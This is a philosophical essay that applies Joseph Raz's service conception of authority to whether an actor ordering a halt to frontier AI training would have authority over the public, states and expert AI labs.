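# Whether an Actor That Halts AI Development Has Authority over Expert AI Labs

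## The question and the service view of authority

Political philosophers use "authority" to mean a right to give orders that others have a duty to obey. Governments claim this right over their citizens. Some researchers now want governments to be able to order a worldwide stop to the development of the most advanced AI systems. Such an order would raise the question of whether governments have authority over AI companies, which employ many of the people who understand the technology best. Someone with no training in AI may have good reason to leave the decision to a well-informed regulator, but it is much less clear that these companies do.

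The service conception of authority, developed by the philosopher of law Joseph Raz (1939–2022), brings out this difficulty most sharply. Finnis (2025), in the British Academy memoir *Joseph Raz*, ranks him as the outstanding investigator of his time of how law gives people reasons to act. On the service conception, one party has authority over another only where following its orders helps the other do what it already has reason to do. This condition may hold for some people and not others, and for one person only on some subjects. So an order to halt AI development might bind the public and poorly informed states, but not a company that judges the risks as well as the body giving the order does.

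### The order and its addressees

A halting actor is a state, coalition, company or other body that orders a stop to advanced AI development and has some power to enforce it. Suppose one orders a stop to all training runs, the long computations in which AI models learn from data, that use more than a set amount of computation. Five frontier labs, companies that train AI systems at or near the highest current capability, must shut down their current runs above the limit and start no others. A state with its own AI testing institute, where scientists examine models for dangerous abilities, must allow no such runs on its territory. The same applies to a state with no such institute and nobody in government who could check the halting actor's claims. Members of the public must not work on, supply or pay for such runs. The halting actor gives them all the same reason, that systems trained above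 the limit carry too great a risk of catastrophe. Some staff at the five labs have studied that risk for as long as anyone who works for the halting actor.

Serious proposals come close to this. Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* for the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. They think the present course of AI development carries an unacceptably high chance of human extinction. They want the world to build what they call an Off Switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional machinery with which a "legitimate authority" could stop all dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide. Using it would begin a Halt, a moratorium that lasts until researchers have justified confidence that work can resume without catastrophe. Emergency measures against an immediate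 threat might come first, then a pause of months to years, then a long moratorium that could run for decades. A purely American pause might be enough in the short term if American companies had a large enough lead, but a longer one would have to cover every country.

Barnett and Scher do not think there is enough political will for a Halt at present, so they mainly ask that humanity keep the option open. They add that building the switch does not require everybody to agree about the risks. That may be true, but using the switch would mean giving orders to people who disagree, which raises the question of authority. They offer three very different candidates for the legitimate authority: the US government, the UN Security Council and some coalition of states. Which of them should control the switch is one of the roughly 400 research questions they list. They prefer collective enforcement,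 perhaps under a treaty with the same obligations for every party.

Barnett and Scher's work also contains a model for the size limit in the standing case. Advanced training needs large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count, and the supply chain for those chips is concentrated. But Barnett and Scher warn that better algorithms may let a smaller run produce an equally dangerous system. A size limit will therefore block some harmless runs and allow some dangerous ones, and people inside a lab may sometimes be able to tell them apart.

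A halt could also come from a single country. In one scenario that Barnett and Scher describe, the US government races to build AI far more capable than human experts. If it succeeded, and the system did what its makers intended, the United States could shut down rival projects and perhaps force other nations into a US-led order. Alternatively, the people running the national project might conclude partway through that their strategy was too dangerous, and turn the project into an effort to stop everyone, including themselves. Barnett and Scher call the racing strategy reckless, but they think a government may well try it. Writers on AI risk use the term "pivotal act" for a more extreme case, in which one developer or small group, usually with the help of its own powerful AI, takes a single decisive step that prevents everyone else from building a dangerous one. Such a group would not ask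 permission, so it could hardly claim that its right to stop others came from their agreement.

### Authority, expertise and power

The authority at issue is practical authority, which Star and Delmas, in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, describe as authority over what people do, as opposed to what they believe. Theoretical authority is expertise that gives others reason to believe what the expert says, but no duty to obey. A weather forecaster who predicts a gale has theoretical authority for the crews in a harbour, so a sensible skipper believes her. The harbour master may know less about weather, but if he has practical authority over the harbour, his order to close it gives the skippers a duty to stay in port. A skipper who sails anyway breaks that duty as well as taking a bad risk.

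In the halt case, an actor can have one of the two kinds of authority without the other. If the scientists at the testing institute published evidence that very large runs were dangerous, the five labs would have reason to believe them, and so a strong reason to stop, but they would have no duty to the institute. The halting actor claims that its order, by itself, gives the labs a duty they did not have the day before.

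Power is also different from authority. A bandit can make people do things, and so can a regulator with heavy fines, but a person who gives in to a threat acts to avoid the penalty and may owe the threatener nothing. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, makes the same point about Raz's idea of a right to rule, in which the command creates the duty and the prospect of punishment can only supply an additional reason. If the halting actor cut off the electricity to a data centre, it would have shown power, but the lab would not have obeyed anyone.

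Raz holds that power and legitimate authority can exist without each other. In *El problema de la autoridad*, the Spanish translation of his 2006 article, he writes that people who merely terrorise or manipulate a population hold naked power, whereas a government that rules without the right to do so at least claims that right. A body may also have legitimate authority and little power. Raz's example is the Polish government in exile in London in 1940, which was arguably the legitimate government of Poland although it had no control over the people living there. Its legitimacy rested on recognition by most Poles and some other countries. He allows that in other circumstances legitimacy may depend on a government's prospects of gaining effective control. So an actor's ability or inability to enforce a halt does not settle whether the labs have a duty to comply.

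### Raz's three theses

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz (2006) asks what could justify subjecting one's own will to another person's. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, finds two puzzles in this problem. The first, a moral one, is how anyone can have a duty to replace their own judgement with another's. The second is how such duties come into being, since an authority seems to create them just by expressing an intention to do so. A lab that had no duty to the halting actor would supposedly acquire one when the actor issued an announcement.

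Raz's answer starts from the reasons people have before any authority tells them what to do. For him, a reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, and Kirby stresses that Raz treats having a reason as a matter of fact, whether or not the person believes it. If a training run might kill a great many people, every lab has a reason not to start it, including a lab whose directors have never considered the risk. An authority can serve a lab in Raz's sense without serving its profits or plans.

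Raz's **dependence thesis** is that an authority's directives should rest on "reasons which already independently apply to the subjects" and which bear on what those subjects should do in the circumstances the directive covers. Placani gives the example of a yacht club board that bans inflatable water toys from the marina. The board should base the decision on members' interest in a well-run marina, not on one director's quarrel with the shop that sells the toys. Raz allows an authority to take indirect routes, such as giving some weight to what its own administration needs to function, as long as its subjects' reasons come first. Kirby counts the thesis among the conditions of legitimacy, so an authority must itself try to weigh its subjects' reasons. A halting actor would be trying to do this if it stopped the five labs because large runs endanger everyone, but not if it stopped them to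 protect its own AI company.

The **normal justification thesis** concerns how to establish that someone has authority. Raz wrote in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that the normal way is to show that the alleged subject will probably comply better with the reasons that apply to him, other than the alleged authority's directives, if he treats those directives "as authoritatively binding" and tries to follow them than if he tries to act on his reasons directly. For example, a tourist crossing a glacier with a professional guide already has reason to avoid the crevasses. He is more likely to avoid them if he does what the guide tells him than if he picks his own way across, and on Raz's view that is normally enough to give the guide authority over him on the ice.

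The test compares two policies, following the guide and relying on oneself, and does not repeat the comparison at each step. Suppose that at each fork one path is safe, and that the guide picks it nine times in ten and the tourist six times in ten. If he always follows her, he takes the safe path nine times in ten, but if he follows her only when he agrees with her, he is relying on his own judgment at every fork and takes it only six times in ten. Unless he can tell which of her choices are mistakes, he benefits from her skill only by following her even when he thinks she is wrong.

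This leads to the **pre-emption thesis**, which holds that an authoritative order replaces some of the subject's own reasons for acting and is not simply weighed beside them. Raz says that a binding directive supplies a reason to do as it directs together with an "exclusionary reason", which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Exclusionary reasons prevail, in his phrase, "not by weight but by kind". Placani reports Raz's comparison with a court's verdict. If two neighbours take a quarrel over a fence to a judge, her ruling replaces the arguments they made to her, so the loser cannot treat it as one more argument for the other side and go on disputing where the fence should stand.

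Pre-emption has limits. Quigley (2023) points out in *Against Deference to Authority* that an exclusionary reason forbids acting on the excluded considerations but not thinking about them, so the loser of a case may go on believing that the judge was wrong. Kirby adds that an order does not exclude reasons for doing what it requires anyway, so a lab that thought stopping wise could stop for that reason too. An order also excludes nothing outside the authority's jurisdiction. Raz accepts that legitimate authorities make mistakes, but holds that within their jurisdiction their subjects should conform even then. If the halting actor's order binds a lab, and the lab's scientists work out that one of their runs is harmless despite its size, they may not go ahead on that basis. If the order does not bind the lab, they may give their calculation whatever weight it deserves, along with the fines,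 the reactions of other labs and everything else.

### Two further conditions

Besides passing the normal justification test, an authority must meet Raz's independence condition, which requires that acting rightly on the matter be more important than deciding for oneself. An aunt with a long record of successful matchmaking might choose a better husband for her niece than the niece would, but she still has no authority over whom the niece marries, because choosing is a large part of what makes the marriage the niece's own. Kirby traces the condition to Raz's idea of autonomy, on which people partly make their own lives by taking up projects, commitments and relationships. The yacht club's rule about water toys easily meets the condition if a member does not care about them, but a rule on something that mattered to her autonomy might not. A lab might claim the same protection for its research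 programme, but a choice that could endanger millions of other people does not obviously qualify.

The other addition is the knowability condition, which requires that subjects be able to find out that the body commanding them has authority. Suppose a passenger collapses on a train and ten strangers, one of them a nurse, start giving instructions. Following the nurse's instructions would help, but if nobody can find out which of the ten she is, anyone who follows her does so by luck. Raz infers that "to exist authorities must be knowable", since an authority can reliably improve people's conduct only if they can reliably identify it. He does not require certainty, only that an inquiry proportionate to the importance of the matter would produce the knowledge. Kirby finds that Raz's writings support different answers on whether the subject must also believe that the authority is legitimate.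 The condition as defined here requires only that the subject could find out.

Raz thinks that authority within these limits leaves people's reason intact, because each subject uses her own judgement to recognise that she will do better by following someone else, as she might decide to rely on a map. Consent plays a small part in the account. According to Kirby, a subject's consent or respect can be enough to justify a regime that narrowly fails the test, but not one that plainly fails it. So the halting actor's authority would not depend entirely on whether the labs had consented. Placani notes, however, that Raz does not think the normal justification test and the independence condition are always sufficient, since other moral considerations may also matter.

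### Why authority reaches some people and not others

Both sides of Raz's comparison depend on who the subject is. The tourist does better by following the guide. A second professional guide in the party who knows the glacier equally well may do no better by following her, so on this test she may have no authority over him. She also has no authority over the tourist once they are back in the village and the question is how he should vote. Quigley calls this kind of authority piecemeal because it varies with the person and the subject matter. Raz's own example is a pharmacologist, who may not be under the state's authority on drug safety.

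For this reason Raz denies that there is a general duty to obey the law. A law has authority over a person where she would do better by accepting it than by acting on her own judgement, and it would be surprising if this were true of every citizen and every statute. Quigley sees this piecemeal approach as one of Raz's main innovations, because it lets him sidestep the philosophical anarchists, who argue that no state can create a general reason to obey it. Raz can accept that claim and still hold that states have authority over many people on many subjects. He also thinks people can have other reasons, including moral ones, to obey the laws of a country whose legal authorities are not legitimate, and he mentions stability as one that people often cite.

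States claim much more than this. A parliament passes one statute for everybody on its territory, decides for itself which subjects to regulate, and does not normally exempt people who understand the subject better than the drafters did. Officials tell these people that they have a duty to comply, not just that they will be fined if they don't. Raz acknowledges that, on his theory, political authorities probably have less authority than many, and perhaps all, of them claim, and less than people generally believe.

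Like a statute, the order to halt sets the same limit for everyone it addresses and demands the same obedience, but Raz's test requires a separate comparison for each of them. The state without an institute has little evidence to weigh against the halting actor's judgement, while the state with an institute has some. The five labs may differ from one another, and a single lab may be expert on how its models behave but not on what foreign governments or rival companies will do next. For the labs, the outcome depends in part on how well they judge the risks and whether a lab that judges them correctly can act alone on that judgement.

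Four answers to the question of the labs' duty deserve a hearing:

1. The halt binds the public and many states but not a lab that judges the risks as well as the halting actor does, because such a lab would act no better by putting the order in place of its own judgement.
2. The halt binds the labs too, because expertise is not the only ground of authority, and a common order may let each lab stop in the expectation that its rivals will stop as well.
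3. An exemption for experts is useless in practice because, as Quigley argues about law in general, people cannot know beforehand exactly where an authority's reach ends, and so cannot let the authority's orders replace their own judgement within it.
4. Knowing better gives nobody a right to command, so a legitimate halt would need some other title, perhaps a democratic one, a view that draws support from Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority*, who argues that the normal justification thesis fails to capture what makes a democratic government legitimate.

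## The view that a halt binds publics and many states but not expert labs

Under Raz's test, a halt order could bind the public and poorly informed states but not a frontier lab that judges the danger as well as the halting actor does. Such a lab might still have other good reasons to stop. Raz accepted results of this kind, concluding in *The Morality of Freedom* that a government's authority is "legitimate to various degrees regarding different people" (quoted in Coke 2018, *Legitimate Authority and Raz*).

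Coke thinks this strays too far from what people ordinarily mean by legal authority, because an account that permits selective disobedience does not accurately describe the obedience that states demand. Raz acknowledged in 2006 that many readers found his account implausible and that it might look too thin. But Coke's objection mostly concerns what states claim. A defender of split authority only needs to show that a halting actor could claim authority over all five labs and be wrong about one of them.

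### From the pharmacologist to the lab

The case for exempting expert labs is modeled on Raz's example of a pharmacologist. In Quigley's version, she has a rare illness, and the law forbids a drug that might help. Most patients would do well to trust the ban because they cannot assess the drug. She can, so the ban does not help her act on her own reasons, and it makes sense for her to decide for herself whether to take the drug. The exemption covers only pharmacology, and she should still defer to the law on the many subjects where she knows no more than anyone else.

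A series of small changes turns this example into the case of a frontier lab. Suppose first that the expert is a company. Its scientists may know everything the pharmacologist knew, but its directors make the decision, so the test has to compare what the company would do on its own judgment with what it would do under the order. If the directors listen to their scientists, the company is still exempt.

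Governments ban a drug for everybody although it may be safe for some patients. Similarly, the halting actor in the standing example bans every training run above a size limit although some of those runs may be harmless. In both cases the expert has information that the drafters of the rule lacked. The pharmacologist has her own test results, and the lab knows how its previous, slightly smaller model behaved.

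The last change is to let other people bear the risk, which weakens the comparison. A pharmacologist who swallows a banned drug mainly endangers herself. An economist writing on Econlib (2016) quotes his own book, where he says that the US drug regulator may have expertise on safety, but that each person is the expert on "your trade-offs between various risks". A reader replied that he knew almost nothing about the risks of millions of drugs and was happy to delegate much of the decision, which is close to Raz's reason for deferring. Neither was discussing risks to third parties.

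The lab is more like a pharmacologist who wants to sell the banned drug. She knows as well as the regulator what the drug does to the liver, so she may still be outside the regulator's authority on that question. But her training did not teach her how much risk of liver failure her customers should face. If the lab has an exemption, it probably covers the facts about its models but not the decision about how much danger strangers should accept.

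Governments do not usually separate disagreements about how harmful something is from disagreements about how much harm to tolerate. In the UK, experts advise and ministers decide, with no obligation to take the advice, as Gossop and Hall (2009) explain in *Clashes between the government and its expert advisers*. Writing after David Nutt was sacked as chairman of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, they mention that ministers had often declined advice to raise alcohol taxes to reduce problem drinking. If ministers reject an expert's advice because they think she is wrong about how harmful a substance is, Raz's test gives her little reason to follow the resulting law on that point. If they agree with her about the harm but are willing to tolerate more of it, her expertise does not settle the disagreement.

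### What following the order would gain

Suppose that half of 100 proposed training runs are dangerous. When sorting the safe runs from the dangerous ones, members of the public get 55 right, while the halting actor and the lab each get 80 right. (These figures are only illustrations, and the evidence on how well real labs judge comes later.) The public would get 25 more right by following the halting actor, but the lab would do no better than it does by itself. The order therefore meets Raz's normal justification test for the public but not for the lab.

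The plain count leaves out how much the two kinds of mistake differ in the harm they can do. If errors are symmetrical, the lab's 20 mistakes are 10 safe runs that it cancels and 10 dangerous runs that it starts. A blanket ban on all 100 runs would be right only 50 times, which is worse than the public's score, but no dangerous run would go ahead. If a single dangerous run could kill a great many people, the lab might comply better with its reasons by accepting the ban, even though it sorts individual runs much better than the ban does.

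A defender of the lab can answer that good judgement includes knowing how often one is wrong. A lab that knew it misjudged one dangerous run in five would not start every run that seemed safe. It would demand much stronger evidence, and if none existed it would stop every run. The figure of 80 therefore has to mean that the lab makes the right decision 80 times in 100, taking into account how bad each mistake would be. A lab that matches the halting actor only at predicting what models will do does not yet qualify for the exemption.

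### Why the public should defer fully and a peer need not

In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz argues against only giving extra weight to the conclusion of an authority that knows better and then acting on one's own judgment. Someone might think the public should treat the halting actor this way. But people cannot tell which of the actor's conclusions are mistakes, just as the tourist cannot tell which of the guide's choices are. Where the extra weight makes people switch to the actor's answer, their error rate falls to the actor's level, but where they still reject it, their error rate stays higher.

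If the public and the halting actor make their mistakes independently, they agree on the right answer in 44 of the same 100 runs and on the wrong answer in 9. In the other 47, the halting actor is right 36 times and the public 11 times. If the public always defers, it gets 44 plus 36, or 80, right. If it defers in half of the disagreements, chosen without any special insight, it gets 67 or 68 right. Partial independence leaves the public with about 12 fewer correct answers because it cannot tell the 11 disagreements in which it is right from the other 36.

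Ehrenberg (2020), in *Medical complicity and the legitimacy of practical authority*, gives a second argument that a binding order should replace the subject's reasons. A legitimate authority has already weighed those reasons in reaching its decision, so anyone who weighs the order alongside them counts some of the same considerations twice.

Raz's argument assumes that the authority makes fewer mistakes than the party it directs, so it doesn't apply between epistemic peers, who are about equally well informed and reliable on a question. Suppose a lab and the halting actor each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and their errors are independent. They agree on the right answer 64 times and on the wrong one 4 times. They disagree on the other 32, and each is right on 16 of these. The lab gets 80 right whether it always defers, never defers, or flips a coin to decide, so deferring doesn't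 reduce its errors.

But the lab would be foolish to ignore the halting actor. When the two agree, they are right 64 times out of 68, or about 94 per cent of the time. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. So if the lab is 80 per cent confident that a run is safe, and then learns that an equally good judge thinks it dangerous, its confidence should drop to about 50 per cent. A lab that went ahead only when both thought the run safe would avoid 8 of the 10 dangerous runs it would otherwise have started, and would give up 8 safe ones. That looks like a good trade if the danger is a catastrophe. The lab could use the halting actor's judgement as evidence in this way without having a duty to obey it.

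Perry's *Second-Order Reasons, Uncertainty and Legal Theory* (1989) provides some theory for this middle position. He treats following an authority, as Raz describes it, as one rational strategy for people who are unsure what they ought to do. He then defines two other kinds of second-order reason (a reason about how to handle one's other reasons) that let an uncertain person keep considering the merits. He is mainly interested in how judges reason, but the idea fits expert labs well, since they know enough to keep considering the merits and have good reason to doubt their own conclusions.

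How much weight the lab should give to the order depends on how much evidence the order provides. If the halting actor's scientists examine a particular run and conclude that it is dangerous, the lab learns a lot. If the halting actor forbids every run above a size limit, the ban would have covered this run anyway, so it gives the lab some evidence that large runs are dangerous as a class but very little about this one. A halting actor that wants expert labs to take its judgement seriously should therefore publish its assessments along with its limit.

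### One order, several subjects

So far this section has given the lab a single score for competence. But deciding whether to start a large training run involves several questions, and being good at answering one does not make a lab good at answering the others.

The lab's best subject is the behaviour of its own models. Its engineers train them, watch them during training and run experiments on them, while an outside body sees whatever the lab lets it see. On the security of the finished system the comparison is closer. The lab knows its own buildings and networks. A halting actor with an intelligence service may know far more about the people trying to steal the model, and may be unable to share what it knows. On the conduct of rivals, a halting actor with inspectors in all five labs would have a clear advantage over any one of them. (This subject also involves coordination, a separate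 ground for authority.)

The remaining question is how much risk others may be made to bear. A lab's skill at measuring what a model can do does not help it answer this. It is not obvious that the halting actor has any special skill here either, and if neither judges the question better, Raz's test does not obviously give the halting actor authority on it. The lab's lack of special skill on this question is the strongest objection to exempting it, but the same lack in the halting actor would weaken its own claim to authority based on knowledge.

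If the halting actor judges better than the lab on some of these subjects, one might conclude that the order binds the lab, since the lab needs every subject to reach a decision. Suppose a decision depends only on model behaviour and security, and is sound when both parts are right. The lab is right about behaviour 90 times in 100 and about security 60 times, while the halting actor is right 80 times on each. If errors on the two subjects are independent, the lab is right about both 54 times and the halting actor 64 times. The lab therefore reaches a sound decision less often, even though it is the better judge of its models.

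The lab does better to accept the halting actor's findings on security and use its own judgement on behaviour than to trust itself on everything or defer on everything. It is then right about both 72 times. I think this is the strongest form of the view, because it applies Raz's test to each subject separately and gives the best result of the three. Raz says that when someone knows that an authority is better than they are in some areas and not in others, it may lack authority over them in the others, and the argument against partial deference does not apply there.

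The lab has this option only if the halting actor announces its findings subject by subject. If the actor only orders a stop, the lab cannot tell whether the order rests on a fear of theft, which the lab should accept on the actor's word, or on a theory about model behaviour, which the lab may have good grounds to reject. Given only the order, the lab in this example does better by obeying it than by relying on its own judgment on every subject.

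### Leading and lagging labs

The five labs in the standing case will not all judge equally well either. Suppose the leading lab gets 85 of the 100 decisions right, because it has already seen problems that appear only in very large models. The weakest gets 65, because it has trained nothing of that size and has to extrapolate. The halting actor still gets 80. By following it, the leader would get 5 fewer decisions right and the weakest lab would get 15 more right, so the order binds the weakest lab but not the leader.

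Perry recounts an example of Raz's that shows what being bound means here. A soldier disobeys an order because he thinks it is wrong, and he turns out to be right. His commanding officer has mixed feelings, since the soldier did the right thing but disregarded a binding order. The halting actor could reasonably feel the same if the weakest lab ran its banned model and nothing went wrong, but it would have no disobedience to complain about if the leading lab did so.

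A lab can lead in capability without being a better judge of danger. It could lead because it spends more on chips and less on safety research, and then it would have no special standing under Raz's test. Who judges danger better also changes over time. Ehrenberg notes that on Raz's view an order may be legitimate for someone now but not in ten minutes. If the leading lab's best safety researchers left for the halting actor, the lab could lose its exemption even though the order stayed the same.

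The test gives the leading lab an incentive to withhold information, because the halting actor's score depends partly on how much the labs tell it. If the leading lab opened its models and test results to inspectors, the halting actor's score might rise from 80 to 90, and its order would then bind all five labs. The leading lab can protect its exemption by keeping its results secret. A defender of split authority can reply that hiding evidence of danger is itself wrong. That seems right, but the test as it stands would still exempt the lab.

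### States of unequal competence

States vary at least as much as labs do. A state without a testing institute is in roughly the public's position and gains a great deal by following the halting actor. A state with a good institute gains less, and one whose own scientists have full access to a leading lab may gain nothing. John Tasioulas, in *The Legitimacy of International Law*, and Samantha Besson, in *Lifting the State Veil*, have both applied Raz's conception to rules that bind states, where unequal competence raises the same difficulty. If authority is tested strictly state by state, a halt treaty could bind most of its parties but not the most technically advanced ones, where the dangerous runs would probably take place.

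The result of the test depends on whose reasons count. Besson's image of a veil suggests looking behind the state to its people. If a state has reasons of its own, such as keeping its power and tax revenue, a government with excellent scientists may be the best judge of how a halt would affect those interests. If a state's reasons are those of the people it governs, its scientists count in its favour only so far as the government uses their knowledge for the people's benefit. A government with excellent scientists that would gamble with its citizens' lives for prestige would then act better on those reasons by following the halting actor.

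The second reading fits the service conception better, because the reason for a halt is that large numbers of people might die, and those people have reason to avoid it. It extends the halting actor's authority to some very capable states. It also makes the halting actor's task harder, because the people of a poor country might gain a lot from more advanced AI, for instance in medicine, and their reasons include the loss of those gains as well as the danger.

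Philosophers disagree more generally about whether Raz's test works beyond the state at all. *Theories of normative legitimacy beyond the state* (2025) describes an impasse in which theorists have tried to hold international bodies to standards made for states, and many have concluded that such bodies can never be legitimate in a robust sense. The article recommends starting from an account of what authority is, as Raz did, and deriving the standard of legitimacy from it. If the halting actor is a coalition or a company, this means first asking what right it claims over the labs and then what could justify such a right. The resulting standard need not be Raz's own test.

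### When a government orders an expert to act

Suppose the halting actor orders a lab to stop, but the lab's own government orders it to continue because a hostile country is close to building the same system. The lab's scientists think the run is too dangerous. The lab now has two bodies giving it orders, and both claim to know better.

Ehrenberg discusses a similar clash in medicine. He calls it medical complicity when a doctor obeys a lawful order from an otherwise legitimate government to act against their best medical judgement about a patient. The state has, or at least claims, practical authority, while the doctor has theoretical authority. Ehrenberg uses Raz's test to ask whether a government could ever know something that made it right for the doctor to give way.

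Ehrenberg begins with two kinds of doctor who already put other people's needs ahead of an individual patient's. An emergency doctor makes one patient wait because another is in greater danger, and an epidemiologist quarantines an infected patient to protect people who are not yet ill. A government might have information that individual doctors cannot get, and so might help them make such decisions. But he does not count following a government's order in these cases as complicity, because doctors already have a medical duty to act this way and the order merely helps them do it.

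The cases are harder when the government has some other purpose. Ehrenberg thinks its reasons would have to be moral, because only moral reasons could compete with the doctor's duty to her patient, and the bar would be very high. He imagines a country where a democratic government has just replaced a brutal dictator who is still popular with a minority, and where the threat to public order far exceeds the government's ability to respond. A government in that position may have serious moral grounds for an order that has nothing to do with medicine. Ehrenberg does not think the doctor's expertise automatically exempts her. He concludes that a legitimate order against her medical judgement would put her in a real ethical dilemma, because obeying a legitimate authority is itself a moral duty.

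His analysis fits the order to continue better than it fits the halt. The government is telling the lab to do something the lab's experts think will endanger people, as the state tells the doctor to act against her patient. The government may know more than the lab about the hostile country, and protecting its citizens from that country is a moral reason of the right kind. So the order could conceivably bind the lab, but only if the government's knowledge of the rival were good enough and the threat grave enough to make the run the right thing to do. The lab's expertise about its model does not rule this out, but it does mean that the government cannot make the order legitimate just by disagreeing with the lab about how the model will behave.

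The halt is more like the quarantine. It would require the lab to refrain from something to protect others, and most labs would not have to do anything that a careful engineer thinks harmful. The lab has to compare itself with each of the two bodies separately. If neither judges better than the lab on any of the relevant subjects, neither order binds and the lab must decide for itself. If both judge better but on different subjects, the lab has to work out which of them is right about the act as a whole. On Ehrenberg's account, at most one of the two orders could bind the lab, because he thinks a command is not legitimate for a person when other considerations outweigh the duty to obey it.

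### Whether the view frees those who create the danger

The obvious objection to this view is that it exempts the wrong people. The order binds members of the public most firmly, but it makes the least difference to what they do because they could not train a frontier model anyway. The leading lab, which could cause the catastrophe, has the most secure exemption.

Ehrenberg's quarantine example suggests an answer. Suppose the infected patient is an epidemiologist who can tell whether he is infectious as reliably as the doctor who orders him to stay at home. On Raz's test, her order may not bind him. But if he goes to a crowded theatre while infectious, he does something terribly wrong, because he already had a duty not to infect people, and his exemption from her order does not remove it.

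The danger to other people gives a lab a reason to hold back even without an order, so a lab outside the halting actor's authority still must not start a run that is too dangerous. If it does, it wrongs the people it puts at risk. The exemption makes a practical difference only for runs that are safe enough, which a bound lab must cancel and an exempt lab may start.

This duty covers recklessness as well as deliberate harm. An expert lab that learns that a peer thinks its run is dangerous has lost much of its justification for thinking the run safe, as the earlier figures showed. If the possible harm is a catastrophe, the lab ought to stop in most such cases. It would be stopping because of the evidence, so it could go ahead if it had strong grounds to think that the halting actor had made a particular mistake. The halting actor might also be justified in using force against a lab that owed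 it no obedience, but that is a separate question.

An exempt lab may have a reason to comply even when it is confident that the run is safe. Coke cites Raz's view that some legal duties, such as avoiding political terrorism, probably apply equally to everyone, partly because disobedience can set a bad example. If the leading lab openly continued training, weaker labs might decide that they were experts too. Coke also says that selective disobedience seems permissible on Raz's theory where it is better informed and would not destabilise the system, but a halt that restrains only five labs might not survive one open exception. Coke's remedy for selective disobedience is abstract judicial review, which lets a court examine a law without waiting for a concrete dispute. Under a halt, this could let a lab challenge the size limit before breaking it.

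I find the reply from the lab's own duties convincing for a single lab. If the lab judges as well as the halting actor, even counting the harm from its mistakes, the world is no less safe when the lab follows its own judgement. But if five such labs each decide for themselves, a dangerous run can go ahead when any one of them misjudges it, whereas under a common order a single judgement decides for all five. That is a reason for the labs to accept a common order even if nobody knows better than they do.

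## The view that labs are bound too, because expertise is not the only ground

A lab that judges the risks as well as the halting actor has nothing to gain from the actor's knowledge, but it may still act better on its own reasons by following the order. Raz never limited his test to expertise. In *The Morality of Freedom* he lists five ways in which an authority can pass it:

1. The authority is wiser, and so better able to work out how the subject should act.
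2. The authority has a steadier will, less open to bias, weakness, impulse, temptation or pressure.
3. The subject would defeat his own purpose by pursuing it directly. He does better to follow one standard in order to meet another, and the best way of doing that is to follow the authority.
4. Deciding for himself costs the subject anxiety, effort, time or money, and he can avoid these costs by following the authority without any serious drawback.
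5. The authority is better placed to achieve something that the subject has reason to achieve but cannot, provided that people acknowledge its legitimacy.

A lab that shows it is the halting actor's epistemic peer has ruled out only greater wisdom as a ground for that actor's authority. The ground that matters most for a halt is the actor's power to achieve what no lab can achieve alone, but the other grounds also have some force.

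### Bias, self-defeat and the cost of deciding

Hershovitz's *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* gives an example of how a steadier will can outweigh greater knowledge. Dave, a doctor, is ill, and another doctor, Eboo, tells him which medicine to take. Dave knows slightly more about the illness, but he is emotionally involved in his own case. If Eboo is the better judge overall because he lacks that bias, he has authority over Dave on this question even though he knows less.

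A lab could be in Dave's position. Suppose its scientists and the halting actor each reach the right answer on 80 of 100 runs. The directors have promised investors a new model by spring and ignore some of the scientists' warnings, so the company does the right thing only 70 times. The order can then bind the company even though its scientists are the halting actor's peers. Whether real labs behave like this is a factual question, and the halting actor may have biases of its own. Its officials may expect more blame for a catastrophe than for a cure that is never developed, or their government may own a rival company.

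The lab might answer that it can correct for its own bias. Quigley suggests a "bias penalty", under which a person who doubts her own impartiality disobeys only when she is, say, more than 75 per cent confident that the authority is wrong. But a biased person may also misjudge how confident she should be. Quigley replies that a bias so deep would presumably also corrupt her view of where she is an expert. He makes this point against Raz, but it also weakens the lab's case, because a lab too biased to correct its estimates of risk has no good grounds for calling itself a peer.

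Direct pursuit of safety can be self-defeating if a lab judges each training run separately. Every new run is only slightly larger than the last one, which did no harm, so the lab may approve each one and end up with a system it would never have approved in a single step. A fixed limit would serve it better. But the lab could set that limit itself, and an outside order is better only if the lab would drop its own limit under pressure, for instance when a rival announced a stronger model. So for a lab, the argument from self-defeat is mostly an argument about steadiness of will.

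Sparing labs the effort of deciding for themselves is usually a weak ground for authority over them. A frontier lab has to study its models anyway to sell them, and saving some staff time is a poor reason to hand over a decision when the possible harm is a catastrophe. The ground is stronger in an emergency, when labs may not have time to decide separately. If one lab finds a dangerous ability on Monday and its rivals could reproduce it by Friday, five separate three-week reviews would take too long, and a single order on Monday evening might be the only decision that comes in time.

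### Two doors and two hundred people

Ehrenberg takes an example of coordination from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. A room has two doors, A and B, on opposite sides. In an emergency, a hundred people inside have to get out and a hundred people outside have to get in. If they all just learned of the emergency at once, each would run to the nearest door and nobody would get through. But someone jumps on a table and shouts, loudly enough for both groups to hear, that people should leave by door A and enter by door B. Nobody has agreed to take orders from this person, but Ehrenberg thinks everyone now has a moral duty to comply.

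The speaker needs no special knowledge, since the opposite instruction would have worked as well. Suppose the building's architect is in the crowd. She knows the doors better than the speaker does, but if she runs to B because it is nearer, she will meet a hundred people coming in. Her expertise does not release her from the order, because the order solves a problem that does not come from ignorance about the building.

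Hershovitz gives the same account of authority over which side of the road people drive on. A body that can enforce one side may have authority over drivers even if its judgement is no better than theirs, because each driver has reason to do what the others do but cannot arrange this alone. He uses Raz's definition of a coordination problem, a situation in which the great majority have sufficient reason to prefer whatever the great majority is likely to do.

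A halt fits this definition less neatly. Nobody in the room wants to leave by B once a crowd is coming in through it, but a lab may be most eager to continue when all its rivals have stopped, because it would then have the market to itself. If only profit counted, the labs would be in a situation closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the others do. But under Raz's test, all of a lab's reasons count, including moral ones. If large runs could kill a great many people, a lab whose rivals have stopped has sufficient reason to stop too, and can no longer argue that someone else would have built the system anyway. Given those reasons, the halt is a coordination problem. The lab will still be tempted by profit, so the halting actor will probably need penalties, which the speaker on the table did not need.

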